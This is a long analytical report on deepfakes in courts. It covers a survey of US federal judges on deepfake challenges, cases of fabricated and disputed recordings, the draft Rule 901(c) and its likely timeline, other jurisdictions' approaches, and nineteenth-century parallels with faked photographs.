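About a third of the cases that people submit to the Force involve authentic media that someone has falsely labelled as AI. WITNESS's submission attributes those labels to "political actors or confused audiences", without saying how many came from each. In an interview published as WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), its executive director, Sam Gregory, described the same third as examples of the liar's dividend or plausible deniability. The submission's wording is safer, because confused viewers are mistaken and gain nothing from the false label. Deliberate denials therefore make up at most a third of the cases.

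Gregory described how people can come to believe a real event was faked without anyone trying to deceive them. Somebody makes a playful AI picture of a real protest, others share it as a real photograph, and people who spot the fake decide that the protest never happened. Sharpening a genuine image with AI can create similar doubt, since detection tools may then flag it. After the Valencia floods, by contrast, some people denied real events outright and said the evidence was AI-generated.

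The one-third figure comes from an unusual pool. Journalists and fact-checkers send in important files they cannot verify on their own, so the pool includes few recordings that are plainly fake or plainly genuine. In an ordinary feed the share would probably be much higher, as in the earlier example where 84% of the clips a viewer called fake were real.

The figure also gives no trend, because WITNESS did not publish yearly case counts or shares with it. Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of authentic content is rising even faster than AI manipulation, but they give no counts. Most fact-checkers' tallies measure something else. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that AI-generated material made up 219 of the 1,067 items the Indian fact-checker BOOM debunked in 2025, or 20.5%, up from 8.35% the year before. That share indicates how often fakes circulate, but it leaves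 out genuine clips that people wrongly rejected.

Experts cannot always determine whether a recording is real. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* summarises three of the Force's audio cases. Experts proved that a politician had called a voter gullible, and that recordings another politician had dismissed as AI were real. They could not determine whether the third, a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians, was genuine. If it was, the leader escaped blame without having to prove anything.

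### Which denials become known

Researchers can count a denial as false only after someone has shown that the recording is real. Suppose 100 politicians call genuine clips fake and 20 are never found out. A researcher who collects proven cases will find 80 and may conclude that experts catch every liar. The collection leaves out the most successful denials, along with recordings that editors never published because they could not verify them.

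News coverage also distorts the list. Reporters write about denials by famous people and denials that fit a story on AI, while a councillor who admits that a clip is real gets little attention. More stories about denials could mean that more politicians are lying, that more people are filming politicians, or that editors have become interested in the subject. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of all the embarrassing recordings that surfaced in a year and a record of how each person responded, which none of these sources provides.

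Failed denials are still useful evidence. Ardol's critics recognised his voice, way of talking and character, and trusted those over his statement. Such familiarity can protect a recording of a well-known person from false denials even when the picture and sound alone prove little, but it mostly can't protect a passer-by's clip of strangers.

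## What judges and jurors have done with disputed recordings

Litigants in US federal courts rarely claim that a genuine recording is fake, a tactic lawyers call the deepfake defence, and judges have usually rejected it. A politician who makes the same claim only has to leave enough voters unsure, but a litigant faces a judge who can demand evidence and an opposing side that can call witnesses and experts. Judges have had more trouble with recordings whose origin nobody could establish.

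### How often federal judges see the problem

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, sent a survey to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge and to the judges of two specialised courts. The Center asked whether any litigant in the judge's cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. It had prepared the survey for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to federal evidence law. The committee published the results in the agenda book for its May meeting.

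Of the judges who received the survey, 931 (45%) replied and 929 answered this question. Fifteen of them, or 1.6%, said yes (95% confidence interval about 1.0% to 2.6%). They were six district judges, seven magistrate judges and two bankruptcy judges. The interval allows for chance but not for who chose to reply. Judges who had dealt with such a challenge had more reason to answer, which would make 1.6% too high. In the extreme case, where none of those who didn't reply had seen one, the share among all the judges surveyed would be about 0.7%.

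Of the 15 judges who reported challenges in 2024 and 2025, ten reported one, one reported two, and four reported three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges among 929 judges in two years, or roughly one for every 70 years a judge spends on the bench.

Even this may be an overcount. The judges gave enough detail for the researchers to trace four cases. The first was a 2022 trial in which the parties argued over whether jurors could see a zoomed-in clip, a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. The second concerned AI manipulation, but the judge's order dates from April 2023, before the period in question, and the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late to count. In the third, the court's files showed no dispute about evidence, so the parties may have settled the matter orally. The fourth is the Texas case described below.

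Of the 13 district and magistrate judges who had seen a challenge, nine had seen one only in civil cases and two only in criminal cases. In Canada, by contrast, the few cases so far have mostly been criminal ones in which someone claimed that credible evidence was fabricated, according to a lawyer quoted in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026).

The researchers also asked judges who had never seen a challenge what they would do with one, and 82% (745 of 905) said they would want something from the challenger before looking into the matter. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that a bare objection "will get a litigant nowhere in most federal courtrooms". But only eight of the 17 judges who answered the same question about real challenges had required an initial showing. If the true share were 82%, a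 result that low would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. Some challengers may have given their reasons without being asked, or the problem may have been obvious, but the hypothetical answers probably make judges sound stricter than they are in practice.

Many judges would also accept a modest showing. Of the 679 who described what they would want, 42% mentioned minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% mentioned expert evidence.

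Judges were divided on whether the rules need to change. Among those who had never seen a challenge, 55% wanted an amendment, compared with five of the 15 who had seen one. The second group is so small that the difference could be due to chance. The committee put off a decision while it studied the results, as Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*.

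The survey measures how often litigants object, which is a poor guide to how often they use fakes. Emily Hazlett, the lawyer quoted by Mach, points out that reported cases reveal little because nobody detects a successful deepfake. The judges also could not report recordings that frightened a party into settling, or genuine recordings that a party decided not to offer because authenticating them would cost too much.

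### Fakes that people passed off as real

In the Texas case, an informant gave federal authorities fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case but gave no reason, so the court's files did not mention the fabrication. It was disclosed in open court only in January 2026, at the sentencing of the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

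A federal grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side, so the accused had no chance to dispute the recording at the indictment stage. The word "deepfake" does not appear in the files of the original case. The researchers' memo does not describe how the informant made the recording, so it may have been an older kind of forgery. The judge mentioned the case in this survey because they thought it belonged there.

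In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the fakes were much cruder. The plaintiffs offered two videos that seemed to show a woman named Geri Haas giving evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the speaker talked in a monotone, did not pause where a person normally would and moved her mouth out of time with the words. The exhibits already included a genuine video of Haas, in which her accent, gestures and choice of words were very different. Another exhibit, a doorbell-camera photograph, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

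Kolakowski dismissed the whole lawsuit as a punishment, to show that the court had "zero tolerance" for passing off deepfakes as evidence. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical skill to examine them.

The case is only partly encouraging. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the federal committee's reporter, called the video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Newer generators do much better, and viewers in the *DF26* test missed nearly half of the clips those generators made. Kolakowski also had a genuine recording of the same woman for comparison, which judges will often lack. If the plaintiffs had invented a witness, or used a recent generator and a good sample of Haas's voice, the video might well have gone unnoticed until Haas herself objected.

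Some fakes never reach a judge. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner whose Forbes article appears in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' papers, describes a claimant who supported a disability claim with an entirely fabricated video of an online medical appointment. Insurers decide most claims without a lawsuit, so fakes of this kind could become common without changing the court figures much.

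### Recordings that a party called fake

The best-known early attempt at the deepfake defence came in *Huang v. Tesla*, a California lawsuit over a fatal crash. The family's lawyers wanted Elon Musk to confirm remarks about Tesla's driver-assistance software that he appeared to make on video in 2016. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers declined to vouch for the recordings, arguing that Musk, like many famous people, was a frequent subject of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker found the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown recorded statements, and she tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about whether he had made the remarks.

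That worked because the speaker was alive, identifiable and within the court's reach. Judges in four federal cases from 2026 that Capra collected had to use other means.

| Case | Recording | Claim | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeMissie v. Ford* (Nevada) | Casino and police body-camera footage of a scuffle | A 2.44-second jolt in the footage showed that somebody had inserted fake speech | Watched the footage, accepted statements from the police and a forensic analyst, and found no sign of alteration |
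| *United States v. Martinez* (California) | Wiretaps | Some recordings were AI fabrications, so the defence should inspect the equipment | Refused the inspection but left the defendant free to argue fabrication to the jury |
| *Burnley v. Valentin* (Virginia) | Phone call in a dispute over a settlement | The voice was a deepfake | Held a hearing and accepted the recording after a witness recognised the voice |
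| *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (Pennsylvania) | Body-camera video of an arrest | The state convicted the plaintiff with AI-altered footage | Rejected the claims on procedural grounds without deciding whether the footage was real |

None of these challenges succeeded, but answering them still took time and money. In the casino case, one man's theory about a jolt in the picture led to a sworn statement, an expert's report and a private viewing by the judge. A party with less money than a casino might have struggled to respond. In the wiretap case, the defendant lost the motion but could still tell jurors that the recordings were fabricated, which may have been the more useful result.

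The phone call raises a different problem. Capra objects that recognising a voice proves little when a cloned voice can fool people who know the speaker. That overstates the problem a bit, since people who knew the speaker in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* were right about four times in five. Recognition by someone who knows the speaker is still evidence, but a judge should no longer treat it as conclusive.

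Some of the rejected challenges in these cases could also be true. A judge who rejects a challenge has found that the challenger lacked evidence, not that the recording is genuine. The person on a recording usually knows whether the event happened, so a fake will often provoke an honest objection. But someone framed by a good fake may have only a denial to offer, and on paper looks the same as a liar. Court records alone cannot show how many of the rejected challenges were true.

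### Iowa and New York disagree

Two 2026 decisions by state high courts show the difficulty more clearly, because in both cases the video was the central evidence and nobody could trace it back to the camera.

In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never found the device that made the video. Amyda argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made, and that AI could have produced the video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

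The trial judge admitted the video. Amyda's lawyer told the jury that it might be a deepfake but offered no evidence, and the jury convicted Amyda. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026, holding that the woman's detailed testimony was enough and that speculation about AI did not raise a genuine question about this video. The decision was unanimous, according to LexBlog. Justice Edward Mansfield, who wrote it, is also a liaison to the federal committee studying deepfakes.

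New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in February, by four votes to three. The county had accused a mother of failing to protect her daughter from the mother's live-in boyfriend, and its only evidence of abuse was three videos. FBI agents had found them on the computer of a man under investigation for trading child abuse material. He said he had hacked into the family's security camera. The mother identified her daughter and the boyfriend in screenshots, and a police investigator testified that the living room matched. When interviewed, the daughter denied that any abuse had happened, but the family court judge found this unconvincing.

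Chief Judge Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, held that the family court should not have admitted the videos, and the court dismissed the case. Wilson relied mainly on a 1999 decision, *People v. Patterson*, in which the court had excluded a shop's surveillance tape although police confirmed that it showed the right shop. The videos in *M.S.* had a more doubtful history than that tape. The hacker never testified, faced prosecution himself, and had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered. About two and a half years passed before the FBI found them. An FBI agent said he had seen no sign of tampering, but nobody had asked him whether he had looked for any.

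Wilson then added that deepfakes have made matching a video's details to a real place "a more suspect form of authentication", because forgers build on genuine pictures of real places and people. This is sound reasoning about likelihood ratios. A sofa that matched the one in the real room used to be strong evidence that a video was authentic, since a forger would have had to film there or build a set. A forger who already has hours of hacked footage from that room can include the sofa with no extra effort.

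The dissenting judges thought the majority had invented the concern about deepfakes. Judge Shirley Troutman wrote that nobody had said the word "deepfake" in the family court and that the ruling would leave abused children unprotected. Judge Madeline Singas argued that the technology could not have produced such a fake when the events took place, as amNewYork's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court* also reports. The videos carried dates from 2019. Wilson answered that realistic manipulation was widely available by 2022, when the police obtained the videos.

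How far the ruling reflects falling trust in video is debatable. Dollinger, a retired judge, writes in *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York* (2026) that the court "appears to have charted a new rule", and Capra thinks the majority was clearly worried about deepfakes. But Wilson insisted that the court had not found that the videos were altered and was only applying *Patterson*. If he is right, the court would probably have excluded them in 1999 too. The remark about deepfakes may matter more in later cases, where lawyers can quote it against footage with a much better documented history.

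The two decisions also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Iowa's rule explicitly lets a party authenticate a recording through its distinctive characteristics, whereas a strict precedent bound New York's judges. The woman in Iowa testified about her own body, clothes and bedroom, but neither person shown in the New York videos testified. A lawyer with an untraceable video would be wise to find such a witness in either state. Still, the Iowa court accepted matching details as proof when the New York majority had begun to doubt them, and other states will have to choose between these approaches.

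Earlier rulings tend to favour Iowa's approach. Singas cites a 2024 Maryland decision, *Mooney v. State*, which discussed deepfakes and held that the party offering a recording need not rule out every possibility of forgery. She also cites a 2019 Colorado appeal court ruling that rejected strict authentication rules for recordings that nobody had given a plausible reason to doubt.

### State and family courts

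Federal judges hear few of the disputes in which homemade fakes seem most likely, because state courts handle nearly all American divorces, custody fights and evictions. Former partners often have hours of audio and video of each other, a strong motive to fake evidence and little money to hire experts.

No data comparable to the federal survey show how common deepfake disputes are in state courts, but *Mendones*, *Amyda* and the New York decision all began there. The 1.6% figure for federal judges is not a reliable estimate for a county family court, where the figure could be several times higher.

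Judge Erica Yew of the Santa Clara County Superior Court, who has worked on the problem with the National Center for State Courts, worries about fakes more mundane than a staged crime, such as doctored deeds and invented phone messages. The center has issued a card of questions for judges to ask when they suspect an exhibit is computer-generated, such as who has handled it and whether other evidence supports it.

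Yew also fears that deepfakes could shift the burden of proof without anyone deciding to shift it. A defendant faced with a convincing fake may have to prove that the event never happened. The dissenters in New York feared the opposite, that an honest party would have to disprove every accusation of fakery. Both fears are reasonable, and a court that guards heavily against one problem makes the other more likely.

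### What experiments suggest about jurors and judges

Jurors seldom explain their verdicts, so a conviction like Amyda's shows only that 12 people were persuaded by everything they heard. An experiment at Florida State University comes closer to measuring how well people in the legal system judge recordings. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes the main findings.

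The participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They too often accepted synthetic images and audio as real, and too often dismissed genuine video and text as fake. Legal training made no difference. Participants were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst. Their confidence fell after the task, but the size of the drop had little relation to how badly each person had done.

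A result below chance is odd, but it doesn't show that people would do better by reversing their answers. If real and fake videos were equally common in the test, participants must have called the real ones fake more often than they called the fakes fake. The choice of clips could easily cause that. The 28 items were spread over four kinds of material, so there were probably only about seven videos, and one strange-looking genuine clip and one excellent fake would have had a large effect. Testing 1,783 people makes chance differences among participants unimportant, but it doesn't reduce the error from using so few videos.

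In *DF26*, viewers were far more likely to accept a fake video than to reject a real one. The Florida State participants leaned the other way, which in a trial would hurt an honest party who offers a genuine recording. The difference may again come from the clips, or from participants expecting to be tricked. The finding on legal training is probably more reliable, because every group judged the same material. It suggests that a judge who screens a video by eye has no advantage over the jurors, though a judge, unlike jurors, can order a forensic examination.

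Trials also differ from this task because participants had to choose between authentic and AI-generated, while a juror in a criminal case can remain unconvinced, and under the burden of proof that doubt leads to an acquittal. Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment comes closest to testing this. In it, a general warning about deepfakes weakened belief in the man's guilt without making his genuine confession seem more fake. A defence lawyer's closing speech could have a similar effect without persuading any juror that the video is a forgery. However, the viewers heard no witnesses and no reply from a prosecutor, either of which might have restored their confidence.

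Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra includes in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' papers, argues that if forgeries become common, jurors will adjust by relying on the witness who presents a recording instead of on the recording itself. Courts already deal with jurors who overrate eyewitnesses and wrongly think they can spot a liar, and mostly rely on cross-examination to correct them. Capra replies that jurors would be fooled for a long time before they adjusted, and would then trust all video less, whether genuine or fake.

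The Florida State results don't fit either account well. If they hold up with more clips, people are already too skeptical of video and not skeptical enough of photographs and sound, so the same jury could reject a real doorbell clip and accept a cloned voice on the phone.

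## How the rules for admitting video in court are changing

The Iowa and New York courts applied state law when they disagreed about untraceable videos. Federal judges follow Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which sets a low bar for authenticating any exhibit. The federal evidence committee has drafted a stricter test for suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but has not approved it. Under the judiciary's normal schedule, the new test could not take effect before December 2029.

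### How a video gets into evidence today

The party offering a video must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the video is what that party says it is. One witness who saw the events and says the video shows them accurately is often enough. The party can also point to distinctive details in the picture, or describe the recording system and show that it works accurately.

The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the video is genuine. A judge who thinks a clip is probably fake should still let jurors see it if they could reasonably find it genuine. The standard is higher in most other disputes about admissibility, where the side offering the evidence must persuade the judge that the necessary facts are more likely true than not.

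A video that satisfies Rule 901 can still be excluded on other grounds, for example because it would mislead jurors far more than it would help them. If the judge admits it, the opposing party may challenge it with witnesses and experts, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

Courts can admit security footage of events that nobody saw under the "silent witness" theory, which treats a recording as evidence in its own right. The law professor Rebecca Delfino explains in *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence* that the party offering the video must show that the version played in court matches the original and that nobody has tampered with it. The theory relaxes the need to account for everyone who handled the file, though many courts still want more than it requires. If the opponent's expert finds a problem in the file's metadata, the opponent can argue that the theory should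 not apply.

Suppose a doorbell camera records a man smashing a car window while the car's owner is asleep. Her lodger, who can also use the camera's app, sends her the clip. She recognises her neighbour and sues him. At trial she testifies that the porch and the car are hers, that the camera records whenever something moves, and that the man looks like her neighbour. The neighbour says the lodger, who dislikes him, made the clip with AI. Most federal judges would probably admit the clip, because a reasonable jury could believe her.

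### The draft Rule 901(c)

In November 2024, the committee considered a version of Rule 901(c) that covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The draft now covers only items that someone says generative AI fabricated, in whole or in part. Capra defends the narrower scope by arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect.

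Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, published the text in May 2026 (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The version in Capra's memo of 15 September, which Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes, has the same two steps:

1. The opponent must present evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the item. An accusation alone is not enough.
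2. If the opponent does so, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

Furman calls the higher standard of proof the draft's key innovation. A witness whose testimony would satisfy Rule 901 today would ordinarily not meet that standard because, according to the draft committee note, a deepfake can fool even someone with personal knowledge of what it seems to show.

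In the doorbell case, a bare denial from the neighbour would not stop the judge from admitting the clip under the ordinary test. But if he produced hotel and toll records that put him 200 miles away, and showed that the lodger had supplied a re-saved copy instead of the camera's original file, that should be enough to make the judge look into whether the clip is genuine.

Say the judge is now 20% confident that the clip is genuine. The owner would recognise the porch, the car and the neighbour in 90% of genuine clips, but also in perhaps 50% of fakes made by somebody who had real footage from the same camera. Her testimony therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and it raises the judge's confidence to 31%, which is too low. If the camera company's records then show that the device uploaded a clip of the same length at that minute, and such a record is 50 times likelier if the clip is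 genuine, confidence rises to about 96% and the clip comes in. If the company has already deleted its records, the clip stays out. (All these figures are invented, and judges don't calculate this way.)

Capra has also proposed listing facts that could support the opponent's challenge:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression flaws
- a copy offered without the original file
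- gaps in the record of who held the file
- glitches in the sound or its timing
- the proponent's known use of generative AI
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa points out that at most two of these eight signs concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. That is sensible because viewers learn little from a clip's appearance. But several of the signs are also common in honest recordings. Messaging apps strip metadata, camera companies delete old footage, and many honest people use generative AI. A litigant who can't afford an expert could have a genuine clip excluded because of how she saved it.

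The draft also does not specify how much evidence the opponent needs. The neighbour's sworn statement that he was in bed is evidence, and jurors may believe him. Many of the judges surveyed in January said they would accept as little as an affidavit. If an affidavit were enough, a liar could force a hearing by risking a perjury charge.

Under the September draft, opponents must normally give reasonable notice before trial, and they can still challenge an item before the jury if it passes the judge's inquiry. The rule does not apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is one. This exception addresses an objection from the Department of Justice, which feared that defendants would use the rule to exclude AI-generated images of child abuse from their own prosecutions. Proposed Rule 707 instead covers the reliability of output that everybody agrees came from AI, such as a facial-recognition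 match offered without an expert.

Rule 901(c) would not stop a lawyer from suggesting that no video can be trusted, and the committee note relies on courts' existing powers to prevent that. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal judge set aside a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured. These rulings matter because, in the bribery experiment described earlier, a general warning about deepfakes weakened belief in a genuine confession.

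### The case for acting and the case for waiting

Delfino has pressed the committee to act since at least 2024. She wanted judges, not juries, to decide whether a recording is authentic, because studies were beginning to show that jurors can't detect deepfakes. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she said the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". Delfino (2025) submitted a revised version, which argued that witnesses and metadata may not be enough to expose AI manipulation. The committee's draft partly matches her position because the judge decides authenticity once the opponent has produced evidence of fabrication.

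*Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Capra, 2024) reviews several other models, including a requirement for corroboration and a plan by the former judge Paul Grimm and the law and computing scholar Maura Grossman. Their plan also began with a showing by the opponent, but the judge would then have weighed the item's value as proof against the harm it could do to the opponent.

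Capra told the committee in May that draft Rule 901(c) would have changed the results of the New York abuse case and the Virginia phone call dispute. The draft would probably have been more lenient than the New York ruling, because nobody in the family court offered evidence that AI had made the videos, so they would have had to meet only the ordinary low standard. In the Virginia dispute, the draft would probably have been stricter than current practice, because a witness's recognition of the voice would ordinarily not have been enough.

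The Department of Justice opposes moving ahead. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that courts have handled edited and photoshopped evidence for many years under the existing rules. She also expected judges to excuse criminal defendants from giving notice, because judges are reluctant to make defendants reveal their trial strategy.

One committee member argued that the rule was premature because offering a deepfake is already a crime and the committee could act once it had real examples. The member also objected that the draft would put unequal burdens on prosecution and defence. Capra gave the example of a defendant who surprises prosecutors at trial with a fake video of their key witness. That video would currently have to meet only a low standard to be admitted. The draft would let prosecutors demand stronger proof that it was authentic.

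Researchers outside the committee have also argued for waiting. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford-based project on trustworthy digital records, reports the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn's view that courts shouldn't raise the bar, especially when it is unclear what a higher bar would stop. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* found that attempts to slip deepfakes into evidence were rare and "readily unmasked", though this doesn't count any that succeeded. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, asked the committee to consider whether the rules are needed and whether they would work for litigants (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*).

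Rule-making is slow, so if the committee waits to adopt Rule 901(c) until fakes are common in federal trials, judges will have to manage for years without it. This is a better argument for acting than Brinsa's, which is that rule-makers would be wrong to wait for "a stack of wrongful indictments" like the one an informant's fabrication caused in Texas. The evidence rules mostly don't apply to grand juries, so Rule 901(c) would not have prevented that indictment.

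The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' answer is to keep a finished draft ready. This saves considerable drafting time, as the committee had already worked on the text at six meetings by May 2026. It does not shorten publication, comment or approval.

### The October meeting and the earliest possible date

In May the committee decided to seek advice from technical experts before going further. Overley called the delay dramatic, while Furman thought a year was a reasonable time to wait to get the rule right.

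In Boston on 15 October 2026, Devin Norder of Meta told the committee that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that any scientific method would ever do so reliably. If they are right, neither side will be able to show whether a file is authentic by examining it, so the burden of proof will decide many disputes. Opponents with no other evidence would fail at the draft's first step, and proponents with only a file and a witness would often fail after that.

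The committee did not approve the draft. A day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) described judges as still considering changes. Five days after the meeting, Brinsa was still calling the text a working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules.

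The Standing Committee, which must approve any proposal before it goes out for public comment, meets on 5 January 2027. The evidence committee brought only items for information to the January 2026 meeting, and without an approved draft it will probably do the same again. The next realistic chance for approval is therefore the spring of 2027. The table uses the calendar that the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, gave for proposals published in August 2025.

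| Step | Proposals published in August 2025 | Rule 901(c), if approved for comment in spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence committee and Standing Committee agree to publish | Spring and June 2025 | Spring and June 2027 |
| Public comment | August 2025 to February 2026 | August 2027 to February 2028 |
| Both committees approve a final text | May and June 2026 | Spring and June 2028 |
| Judicial Conference approves | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2028 |
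| Supreme Court adopts the rule and sends it to Congress | By 1 May 2027 | By 1 May 2029 |
| Rule takes effect unless Congress intervenes | 1 December 2027 | 1 December 2029 |

Each year of delay in the committee would push the last date back a year. In 2024, Delfino expected judges to wait at least three to five years, and December 2029 is already slightly past the end of that range.

Proposals can also fail late in the process. In May the committee voted 7–2, with the Department of Justice's support, for a rule making it harder for prosecutors to bring up a defendant's past convictions. According to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the Judicial Conference's executive arm then intervened and the department withdrew its support. The department would oppose Rule 901(c) from the start. Congress could legislate faster, but in May the committee's staff knew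 of no pending bill that would directly affect the evidence rules.

### States, agencies and other countries

Other rule-makers have moved faster, mostly by changing something other than the standard for admission. A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. Lawyers risk punishment if they offer an exhibit they should have known was fabricated and don't disclose that. Because the side offering the video has to check it, the opponent can benefit without an expert. The law does little about people who represent themselves, who are common in family courts, or about fakes good enough to get past a careful lawyer. Utah may go further, as the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its own Rules 901 and 707 as "in draft" in January 2025.

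Federal agencies, which hold many hearings outside the courts, could also adopt their own test. Tech Policy Press reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 raised the possibility of a standard for agencies resembling Rule 901(c). Less than a year later, the Department of Justice told the committee that existing rules were adequate for the courts.

Canada's federal evidence statute sets a low bar, much like Rule 901's. It requires only evidence capable of supporting a finding that an electronic document is what it purports to be. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidance can help judges apply that test but can't replace it. Ontario's draft civil rules could bind litigants, but only in that province's civil courts.

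English civil courts treat a disclosed recording as authentic unless the other side serves a notice requiring proof at trial. The neighbour in the doorbell case could serve that notice without any evidence of fabrication, so an English litigant can challenge a video more easily than an American one could under Rule 901(c). But a litigant who misses the deadline normally has to accept the video as authentic. Easy challenges probably do less harm in England because judges decide most civil cases without a jury and can give weak objections little weight.

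The European Union has no common rule for admitting video in national courts. Its AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but that requirement will not deter someone forging evidence.

### What a stricter rule would mean for trust

A stricter rule could mean that judges have stopped trusting video. The draft note justifies the higher standard partly on the grounds that deepfakes are now easy for anyone to make and hard for jurors to detect. But a stricter rule could also help keep video trustworthy, because jurors have better reason to rely on the remaining recordings if judges exclude the doubtful ones.

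How judges treat recordings that nobody has challenged with evidence is the best sign of whether they have lost trust in video generally. A court that required expert proof for every doorbell clip would have stopped presuming that ordinary footage is genuine. Proposed Rule 901(c) keeps that presumption and, according to the committee note, would not require proponents to prove at the outset that each video is not a deepfake. Adopting it would therefore be weak evidence of such a loss of trust. A run of state rulings that excluded unchallenged footage would be much stronger evidence.

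The lack of a new rule is also hard to interpret, because few disputes may be reported even if fakes are common. A rule that took effect in December 2029 would reflect decisions the committees made in 2027 and 2028, so its date would be weak evidence of when judges' trust had changed.

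## What happened when photographs became easy to fake

Photographers could alter pictures almost from the start, and in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. People kept relying on photographs after that scare and after a later one over digital editing. Photography is the best available precedent for video because there is a record of how long judges and editors took to adjust, although faking a photograph was much harder than generating a video is now.

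### Photographs as illustrations of testimony

The French government made Louis Daguerre's photographic process public in 1839. Many early writers thought that light drew photographs by itself, and in 1860 one of them declared in London's *Art-Journal* that a photograph "cannot deceive". For about twenty years, long exposures and other technical limits made photographs of little use in legal disputes. Carter (2010), in *Ocular Proof*, traces the earliest American precedent for using them to 1859, when the Supreme Court compared photographs of seals and signatures and found that a land grant was forged.

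Lawyers then argued about what kind of evidence a photograph was. In an English bigamy trial in 1864, the judge told jurors that a photograph of the first husband was much like a witness's memory of a face. In a Massachusetts dispute over a $2 million estate, one side called photographs "hearsay of the sun" because nobody could establish the conditions under which they were made. An 1869 article in the *American Law Register* argued that photographs were better evidence than eyewitnesses, who forget and make mistakes.

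Also in 1869, William Mumler faced a fraud charge in New York for selling portraits in which a ghostly figure appeared beside the sitter. According to The American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*, the preliminary hearing lasted seven days. Photographers explained how to get the same effect with darkroom tricks, and the showman P. T. Barnum also testified against him. According to an article from Connecticut College, the judge was suspicious but let Mumler go, largely because prosecutors could not show which trick he had used. Showing that such pictures could be faked did not prove that Mumler had faked his, and the Iowa Supreme Court reasoned similarly about AI in *State v. Amyda*.

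The *New York World* was more alarmed. "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" it asked, in a column that Habgood-Coote compares with recent warnings about deepfakes. The newspaper imagined a faked picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace and worried that future historians would be confused. Some people, if anything, remained too trusting. According to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*, William Hope's spirit pictures, made with double and triple exposures, were popular with bereaved families after the First World War, about fifty years after Mumler's hearing.

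Judges did become warier of photographs. In the 1870s American courts heard testimony that some photographs in evidence were blurred, misleading or tampered with. In 1881 New York's highest court reached a compromise that let a photograph help the jury if a witness testified that it was a correct likeness, though the other side could still dispute it. According to Carter, courts across the United States used this standard by the 1880s, and British courts used it by the mid-1890s.

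The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin explained the compromise in *The Image of Truth* (1998), which Carter summarises. Witnesses had long used maps and diagrams to explain what they saw, so judges treated photographs as another kind of illustration. This required no new rule and kept spoken testimony central. John Henry Wigmore's influential 1904 treatise took the idea to its limit, holding that a picture offered as proof "is somebody's testimony, – or it is nothing".

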